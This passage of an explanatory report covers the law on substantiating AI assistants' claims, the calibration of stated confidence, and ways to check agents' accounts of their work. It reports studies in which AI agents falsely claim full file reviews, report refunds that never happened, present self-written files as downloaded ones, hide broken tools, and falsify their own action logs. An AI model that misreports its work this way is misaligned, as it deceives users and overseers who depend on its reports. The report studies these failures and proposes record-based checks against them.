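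Some of these cases have little to do with measuring an AI system. For example, the FTC accused the startup Air AI of misleading small businesses about earnings, growth and refunds. The company agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, CFO Dive reports. The IntelliVision case is closer to the insurer's claims. That company settled allegations that it lacked support for calling its facial recognition software free of gender and racial bias, according to the FTC's list of AI cases.

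On 1 July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, and it took comments until 31 July. The proposal concerns companies that steer their systems' outputs, including in response to state laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities.

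### Rules in the EU and California

American companies can avoid the substantiation rule by saying nothing about accuracy. The EU's AI Act does not allow this for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act sets no general minimum percentage. Their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it, along with the information about expected performance that Article 13 requires.

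Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to monitor the system after its release, in line with the provider's instructions, and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. A declared accuracy of 95% should therefore be reviewed if live data show 88%.

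The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. Answering questions about home insurance is probably not one of them, so an insurer whose assistant does this would have no duty under these articles to declare an accuracy figure.

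California has a narrower rule for claims about identity. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using terms in the systems' advertising or functionality that falsely imply that a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. A company can't defend such a claim by showing that its system is accurate. The insurer's "I am a licensed adviser" would still be false, but the law doesn't cover it because it concerns insurance, not health care.

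### Air Canada's chatbot

A company may have to pay for a chatbot's false statement even if no employee wrote it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights and applied in time, but could not get the refund. The chatbot's reply had linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel.

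Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

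The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company made a false statement without taking reasonable care, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but another deployer might be able to defend itself with records of how it tested its chatbot and corrected known errors.

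The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limited weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the sum in dispute was small. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "only rather superficially". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step from earlier cases about companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

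### Is a generated sentence the deployer's claim?

Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about fares, but it made no claim about its own abilities. Claim B, "I have read all 12 documents in your file", is such a claim, and nobody at the insurer wrote it. If it is false and a customer loses money, the reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that the insurer may have to compensate her. None of the cases above settles the separate question of whether the insurer needed evidence for the claim before the assistant generated it.

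The FTC's language supports treating the sentence as the insurer's claim. The 1984 statement applies to express and implied claims "however conveyed", and the FTC (1983) policy statement on deception covers both spoken and written representations. A salesperson can make a claim for a company without a script, so the fact that no person wrote the sentence doesn't settle the question. The insurer also chose the model, wrote its instructions and holds the logs, while the customer can check almost nothing. If generated sentences didn't count, the insurer could remove claim A from the screen and let the assistant make the same claim in conversation.

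California's AB 489 supports the same conclusion for health care. It covers a system's functionality as well as its advertising, so it appears to apply to titles that a chatbot gives itself.

A duty to hold evidence in advance makes most sense when somebody knows the claim in advance. In 200,000 conversations a month, the assistant will generate some sentences about itself that nobody could have predicted. In its 1984 statement, the FTC accepted that firms are unlikely to have evidence for implied claims they don't think they are making, but it expected them to anticipate reasonable interpretations of their advertisements. One could apply the same limit to generated sentences and require a deployer to have evidence only for those it should have expected. This is only an analogy, because the FTC was writing about advertisements that people had composed.

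Workado's case slightly supports a narrower reading. Its tool showed customers verdicts on their sentences, such as "This reads very robotic", but the FTC's complaint challenged only the advertised accuracy. However, the FTC may have had other reasons for leaving the verdicts out, and their wording was fixed, unlike a chatbot's.

The insurer could also point to its on-screen advice to check important answers with staff. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that the right information was a click away, but it didn't argue that it had warned customers about chatbot errors, so a clear warning might have more effect. A warning is awkward next to a claim of 98% accuracy, since the insurer would be asking customers to both trust and doubt the assistant on the same screen.

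The most sensible dividing line is probably whether the deployer could have expected the assistant to make the statement. Suppose an insurer's logs record its assistant telling 30,000 customers last month that it had read every document in their file. The insurer should expect that statement, and should have evidence for it or stop the assistant from making it. If the assistant once told a single customer that it had inspected her roof by satellite, the insurer may owe her compensation, but it probably could not have prepared evidence for that statement.

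The insurer can act on this without waiting for a court. It can search its logs for sentences in which the assistant describes its own work, accuracy or status. If a sentence is common, the insurer can test it, instruct the model to stop using it, or have ordinary software display a measured version instead. For claim B, the last option is the easiest to defend.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

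No statute or FTC document sets the amount of evidence required for an AI system according to the consequences of an error. The scale below is a judgement based on the FTC's factors, with the most weight on harm and some on cost.

| What could happen if the claim is false | Evidence to hold before making it | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A small inconvenience that the customer soon notices, such as having to ask again | A documented check on a modest sample of typical cases | "I usually reply within ten seconds" |
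| A financial loss that the customer may discover months later | A random sample of live answers from the stated configuration and operating domain, graded under a fixed rule and large enough to clear the threshold | A |
| A similar loss, where a complete record of the task is cheap to keep | That complete record, checked by software each time the claim appears | B |
| Serious injury or death | A count of failures over a very large exposure, judged by qualified reviewers, with an estimate of the failures they missed and a check by someone independent of the product team | C |

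Claim A belongs in the second row because a customer who wrongly believes that her policy covers floods may not buy the cover she needs. If the assistant's true accuracy is 94% and it answers 100,000 policy questions a month, 6,000 answers will be wrong, compared with the 2,000 that the claim implies. Spending 330 hours on grading is reasonable given that difference.

If claim B is false, it could cause the same kind of loss, because the customer may stop looking for an exclusion in a document that the assistant never opened. Claim B needs a stricter check than claim A because the insurer can verify every instance with almost no effort.

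The insurer can't make claim C on launch day, however well the assistant did in testing. It must have the evidence before it makes the claim, and much of that evidence can come only from hundreds of thousands of live conversations. Until it has that data, it can tell customers about specific precautions that it can verify before launch, such as the fixed emergency instructions for gas.

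## Whether a system's stated confidence can be trusted

To check a claim such as "I am 90% sure that your policy covers this leak", the insurer has to count how often the assistant is right when it says it is 90% sure. If it is right about 90% of the time, a customer can trust the figure.

### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The insurer instructs the model to end each answer with a percentage. This works with any model, but the model sometimes leaves the figure out or words it so that software can't extract it.

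Another way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. If a question has options A to D, the probability of "B" can serve as the confidence in B. Many providers don't release these numbers. In free text they also depend on wording, because the probability of an answer is split among the different ways to phrase it, such as "yes, it's covered" and "your policy pays for this".

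The insurer could also ask the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, so eight matching answers would give 80%. This costs ten times as much, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a confidence of 100%.

The methods can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on ten-option exam questions, using models that got 16% to 29% right. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Small models are especially poor at stating confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right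 or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose the insurer's staff grade 1,000 answers that the assistant gave as "90% sure" and find 780 correct. The assistant is overconfident by 12 percentage points at this level. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around 78% runs from about 75% to 81%.

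Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps at all levels into one number. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the average stated confidence in the bin, and a_b is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose the assistant's 100,000 policy answers in a month look like this:

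| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96,000 | 99% | 0 points | 0 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 78% | 12 points | 0.0036 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 60% | 10 points | 0.0010 |

When the assistant states 90% confidence, it is wrong more than twice as often as that figure implies, even though the ECE is only 0.0046 (less than half a percentage point) and overall accuracy rounds to the 98% in claim A. These are the answers where a customer most needs an accurate figure, so the insurer should check the gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each confidence level as well as the average gap.

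ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins. If half the answers in a bin have a stated confidence of 80%, half have 100%, and each half is right 90% of the time, the bin shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy, even though each half is off by 10 points.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The 1,000 answers at "90% sure" score 0.186. They would have scored 0.172 if the assistant had said 78%, the share it got right. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. However, the score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

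### Discrimination

A system that reports 96% confidence in every answer and is right 96% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But a customer who sees "96%" beside the answer about her leak can't tell whether that answer is more likely to be right than any other. To show her that, the system also needs discrimination, which means giving higher figures to right answers than to wrong ones.

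The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The system that always gives 96% scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and perfect separation scores 1. The assistant in the table scores about 0.75.

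A deployer can fix poor calibration far more easily than poor discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex judge 100 software repairs attempted by another copy of the model. It gave them a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed success, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at only 0.58 because a rising curve leaves the repairs in the same order. On 100 new tasks, the ECE would usually be higher than 0.01, since chance alone tends to leave a gap of a few percentage points.

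### Results on single questions

Stated confidence is close to actual accuracy in some current models but not in others. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were right. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 95% of its answers were right. Its lower figures also carried some information, since only 65% of its answers were right when it stated 80% to 89%. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, Fable 5 was slightly overconfident in its answers at 90% or above, averaging 93.5% confidence with 89% right.

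The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller than it looks. Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Also, 41 questions from one company's test are a small basis for judging any model.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 15 somewhat older models on its own set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were almost impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random and always said "25%" would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models scored worse than the random guesser would. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as one of the best. A deployer that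 moves to a cheaper model in the same family can't assume that its confidence figures will be equally good.

Even leading models can fail to state higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six of them on the narrow task in its title. For five, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a stated confidence mainly indicated which model had produced it.

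### Predicting success on longer tasks

A system could also estimate whether it will complete a whole task, such as preparing a customer's damage claim. The idea grew out of work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Kaddour and colleagues report that this work showed language models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model overestimated its success in the coding tests described earlier. A second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model accepted or declined nine job offers in a row, earning a dollar for a correct program and losing a dollar for an incorrect one. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and ran 512 sequences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept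 accepting too many and roughly broke even. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were close to rational given those predictions, so the main problem was the predictions.

In another experiment, researchers followed ten models through 499 software repairs and asked them for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

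Kaddour and colleagues used harder repairs and compared estimates made before and after the work. They also tried telling the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

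Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, which Platt scaling could have done with less compute. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for bad repairs than for good ones, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Growing doubt during the work was not a useful warning either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds a similar problem in long research tasks, where early confidence doesn't predict failure. Stated confidence becomes much more predictive after the system changes its search direction for the last time, but a deployer watching the task can't know at the time which change is the last.

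The software results come from tasks where a test can show whether the program works, and from models that newer ones have since replaced. They don't show how often an insurance assistant would be overconfident, but they are a good reason for a deployer to measure its own system before using its confidence estimates to choose which work a person checks.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers this way. Under this scheme, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing gives a higher average score whenever the model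 has any chance of being right, so developers who select and train models for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is three points at a threshold of 75% (the paper prints two, apparently by mistake) and nine points at 90%.

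This argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it explains inflated percentages less well, because a model could guess and still label the guess "20% sure". Some evidence does connect training to the percentages. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that its token probabilities were well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that Xie and colleagues (2026) also trace overconfidence to training methods that optimise a reward.

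However, overconfidence isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks to produce better-calibrated models, but they don't test whether this would work.

### What introspection experiments add

If a model could reliably observe its own internal state, a deployer might have more reason to trust its confidence without checking how often it is right. Lindsey's experiments tested whether models could detect a concept inserted into their internal state, which is more specific than testing whether a self-description happens to be true. The best models detected the concept only about a fifth of the time.

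Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. First, the model's description of its state must be accurate. Second, the description must depend on the state, so that changing the state changes the description. Third, the state must influence the description inside the model, because a model that infers its state by rereading its own output is only doing what any reader could do. Fourth, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. Inserting a concept into the model tests the second condition directly, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect.

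In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the reply, and the model said it had meant to use the word. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier state. It also shows that an account based on that state can still be wrong, since the intention came from the experimenter.

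Later findings are mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that the best Claude models almost never reported a concept when nobody had inserted one. It also describes how Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and examined a simpler explanation, that the altered model merely finds its input text unusual. Rivera and Africa (2026) raised detection to as much as 95.5% with a little extra training, so the ability may improve quickly.

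To find out whether answers given as "90% sure" are right nine times out of ten, a deployer has to count how many of those answers are right. Even perfect detection of inserted concepts wouldn't show this.

### How a deployer can make the figure usable

The insurer needs to do that counting on its own customers' questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields and can change when a provider updates the model. A good result on general-knowledge questions last spring is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on home insurance questions today.

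The insurer first fixes the wording it uses to ask for the percentage, because different wording can produce different figures. It saves each answer's percentage with the release number and hides the percentage from the staff who grade the answer. Only 3% of the answers in the example come with a stated confidence of 90%, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 60 of them. It is better to draw a separate random sample at each percentage, for example 1,000 answers at 90%. The insurer can use the same grading rule as for claim A.

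Next the insurer randomly splits these 1,000 answers in half, keeping each customer's answers together. In the first half, 395 of 500 answers are right, so the insurer replaces "90%" with 79%. If the assistant used many different percentages, the insurer could fit a curve, as in Platt scaling, instead of correcting each percentage separately.

The insurer uses the second half to test the correction. Here 385 of 500 answers are right, or 77%, with a confidence interval from about 73% to 81%. If the insurer had decided beforehand to accept a corrected figure that fell inside an interval no more than ten points wide, the 79% would pass. Without the limit on width, even a badly wrong figure could pass a test of 20 answers, because the interval would be so wide. The insurer should also check common types of question separately, because 79% could be an average of 90% for leaks and 50% for floods.

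The insurer can now decide when the assistant should hand a question to a person. Suppose a correct immediate answer saves $10 of staff time, a wrong one costs $60 on average, and a member of staff would get the question right. If p is the probability that the assistant's answer is correct, answering saves money on average when 10p is greater than 60(1 − p), or when p is above about 86%. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers uses the same reasoning, with points instead of money.

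The uncorrected figure of 90% would clear that threshold, so the assistant would answer 3,000 questions a month at a loss to the insurer. With the corrected figures, it passes those questions to staff, along with the 1,000 at the lowest level. Staff then receive 4% of the questions, including 1,060 of the 2,020 that the assistant would get wrong each month. The other 960 are among those it answers as "99% sure", and no threshold below 99% will send them to staff.

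The insurer shows customers a percentage only if that confidence level has enough graded answers and passes the test. The insurer's software should print the figure rather than the model, because the model would keep writing its uncorrected "90%". If the model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, correction will give almost every answer the same figure, and the insurer might as well publish the model's average accuracy.

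*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that users may trust a precise number too much even when the system is well calibrated on average. "About 8 in 10 answers like this are right" is probably safer than "79%", because it reminds the customer that the number describes a group of answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a percentage, and guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It needs questions with a known list of possible answers. The insurer could use it to classify leaks as "covered", "covered with conditions" or "not covered".

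The insurer takes 999 past questions with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. For 90% coverage, the insurer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its cutoff. (With n questions and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) If the cutoff is 0.7, the insurer keeps, for each new question, the set of options with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives three options 85%, 10% and 5%, the set contains one answer. If it gives them 48%, 42% and 10%, the set contains two, and the question can go to a person.

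The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model tends to produce larger sets. It applies to average coverage over all questions, so coverage could be 95% for leaks and 60% for floods. It also doesn't ensure that single-answer sets are right 90% of the time.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question and the 999 old ones must be like cards from one shuffled deck, with nothing about their scores to distinguish the new one. This assumption can fail in live use if customers start asking different questions, or if the same questions go through a changed configuration.

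Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of changing the configuration while keeping the questions and trained models the same. They varied how coarsely the computer stores the model's numbers, which deployers adjust to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. On one exam benchmark, eight small models achieved 90.2% coverage on average when the settings stayed the same, but only 63.9% when the cutoff had been set under other settings, and 50.8% in the worst case. Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the most likely option, so a correct answer ranked second may no longer reach the cutoff.

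The loss of coverage varied a lot between models and datasets, and sometimes coverage rose. A deployer can protect itself by finding a cutoff for every configuration it might use and applying the highest one. Customers then get larger, less useful sets, and the protection doesn't extend to configurations the deployer never tested. An insurer that rents its model may not be told when the provider changes one of these settings.

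Changes in the outside world can do as much damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some and by more than 70% on others. Standard statistical checks detected the change in all eight, but the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to how much coverage had fallen. If a storm filled the insurer's app with questions about flooding, such a check could detect that the questions had changed. The insurer would still have to grade new answers to find out whether its sets contained the right answer 90% of the time.

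## Checking what a system says it did and what it says it is

To check a stated confidence of 90%, the insurer has to grade hundreds of answers. Claim B, "I have read all 12 documents in your file", is easier to check because the insurer's software can record which documents the assistant opened. If the record lists only nine, the assistant has overclaimed, meaning that it reported work the record shows it did not do. The insurer can determine this without knowing whether the assistant meant to mislead or whether its answer about the policy was right.

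### Overclaiming in long reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file reviews for AI agents (models that do tasks by opening files, running commands and using other tools). The agents reviewed a billing service's code, a company's server settings, a payments service awaiting release, 240 mathematical proofs, and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. They then wrote a one-page brief on each collection. The tools worked, and every collection was small enough for each of the eight commercial models tested to process at once. The instructions also asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review.

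Eleven models did each review 20 times. A twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three reviews of code and settings, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it, including in search results. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each of these agents' final message and brief with the list of untouched files:

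| What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups together make 80.4% of incomplete reviews misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

A user who reads "I reviewed every file" needs to know how often that claim is true. The paper doesn't say how many of the 366 complete reviews included the claim, but even if all of them did, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would be true. The upper limit is lower for claims to have read every file in full. Agents saw every line that the researchers could track in only about 220 runs, so at most about 220 of 629 such claims (35%) were true.

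Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. A deployer that looks only for false statements would miss reports that are true but misleading. For example, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

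### What the agents missed

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

The false claim didn't cause these misses, and some of the difference may come from the mix of tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, whose defects were hard to find. But their users at least knew that someone still had to check the rest.

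Opening a file doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice what is wrong with it. When all the evidence for a defect had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model only one defective proof. In some runs it rewrote the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified the proof as checked line by line. A log of opened documents would not reveal this error, which is one reason the rewritten claim B avoids the word "read".

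### Delegating the reading

Many agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back to the first. The researchers ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring delegation in half of them and forbidding it in the other half:

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
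| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews but did not make the accounts of incomplete ones more honest. Misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 because many more reviews were complete. A user would probably prefer the agents that delegated, but if one of them disclosed no gap, the user would have even less reason to trust it on that basis.

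Delegation also makes it harder to establish what an agent has read. OverclaimBench credits the main agent with anything its subagents read, although the main agent may have seen only their summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If the insurer's assistant delegates, its log should show which copy of the model received each document.

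### How far the result applies

The 67.9% figure is not a general rate for AI agents. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across them because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

The judge classified each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, but the coverage figures don't depend on the judge because software calculated them from the transcripts. The researchers keep the files private to prevent future models from training on them, so outsiders need approval to repeat the test exactly.

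An insurer's 12 documents are a much smaller job than 240 proofs, so its assistant may well open all of them nearly every time. The insurer can check this in its own logs.

### Customer service, broken tools and everyday coding

Customer service is closer to the insurer's situation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families changed flights, processed returns and fixed phone problems. The test software compared the company's database at the end of each conversation with what it should have contained. In one failure, the agent told the customer it had refunded $686 to her card, but the database contained no refund.

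In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures were of this kind, which Advani calls false success. Most tasks succeeded, so false successes made up about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only telecom worked this way and it may have differed from the other two domains in other respects.

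Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with deliberate obstacles, such as a file that no tool could open. With the file unreadable, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they had been asked to download. Newer models may behave differently. Some tasks also required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment more common. If the insurer requires its assistant to answer "covered" or "not covered", it should therefore add an option for "I could not open the document".

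Two studies of programmers' real conversations with coding agents suggest that agents also misreport their work outside tests. One of them, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work. That share grew over time, while the overall rate of such episodes fell. The method misses every false report that the developer believed.

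*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this gap by checking agents' reports against the records for a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sample came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so company projects may differ. The study also counted wrong technical explanations, so the figure covers more than overclaiming.

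In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agent had often done real work. In one case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check but was still running the old version.

### Can training fix it?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers two explanations for overclaiming but tests neither. One is that graders used in training reward a convincing final message, so a report that admits a gap scores lower than one that hides it. The other is that training tasks were easy enough for the agent to do all the work it reported, so training never distinguished between finishing a task and saying it was finished. The difference appears only later, on tasks where the work is tedious but claiming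 to have done it is still easy.

OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.6 without it. The OverclaimBench tasks were also possible to complete, and a model might learn to admit that it can't open a file without learning to admit that it skipped 85 files it could have opened. Either way, a deployer can't assume that a provider's honesty training covers the deployer's tasks.

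Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the work and the report separately. Suppose an agent was asked to add a label to seven buttons and added it to six. It would lose credit for the missing label, but if it reported "six of seven", the report would get full marks for accuracy. If it claimed all seven, the report would score badly. The report would also score badly if the agent was too cautious to claim any, because otherwise agents could learn to avoid errors by saying very little.

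An automatic checker could supply these scores during training, but if it makes mistakes, the agent may learn to write false reports that the checker misses. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether their proposal makes reports more accurate or whether it slows the work.

The insurer can't retrain a model it rents. It can instruct the assistant to report honestly, but instructions brought only limited improvement in Guo and colleagues' tests. Checking the assistant's statements against records works regardless of how the provider trained the model.

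### Matching each statement to a record

The insurer starts with the log. Each time the assistant requests a document, the document service should record the file, its version, how many pages it returned and how many the file contains. A second entry should record how much of that text the software passed to the model, because the software may cut a long document short.

Agents have sometimes falsified records of their own actions, so the assistant must not have permission to write to the log or delete from it.

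Next, the insurer splits the assistant's message into statements that can each be true or false. For each one, it looks for the record that should exist if the statement is true. Suppose the assistant writes: "I have read all 12 documents in your file. Your policy was active on 3 March. I have sent your damage report to the claims team. Nothing in your file excludes this leak."

| Statement | Where to look | What the insurer finds | What the customer sees |
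|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 12 documents | Log of the document service | Full text of 9 documents reached the model | "9 of 12 documents opened", with the other three named |
| Policy active on 3 March | Policy database | Active on that date | The original statement |
| Damage report sent | Claims system | No report received | "Your report has not been sent", with a button to send it |
| Nothing excludes the leak | All 12 documents | Three documents still unopened | A message that staff will check |

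A record must also be about the specific thing claimed. An entry for last year's policy doesn't show that this year's was active, just as the health check on the old version didn't show that the fix was working. Yang and colleagues' annotators left a claim unresolved when they couldn't settle it from the records. The insurer should do the same, and not present an unresolved claim to the customer as fact.

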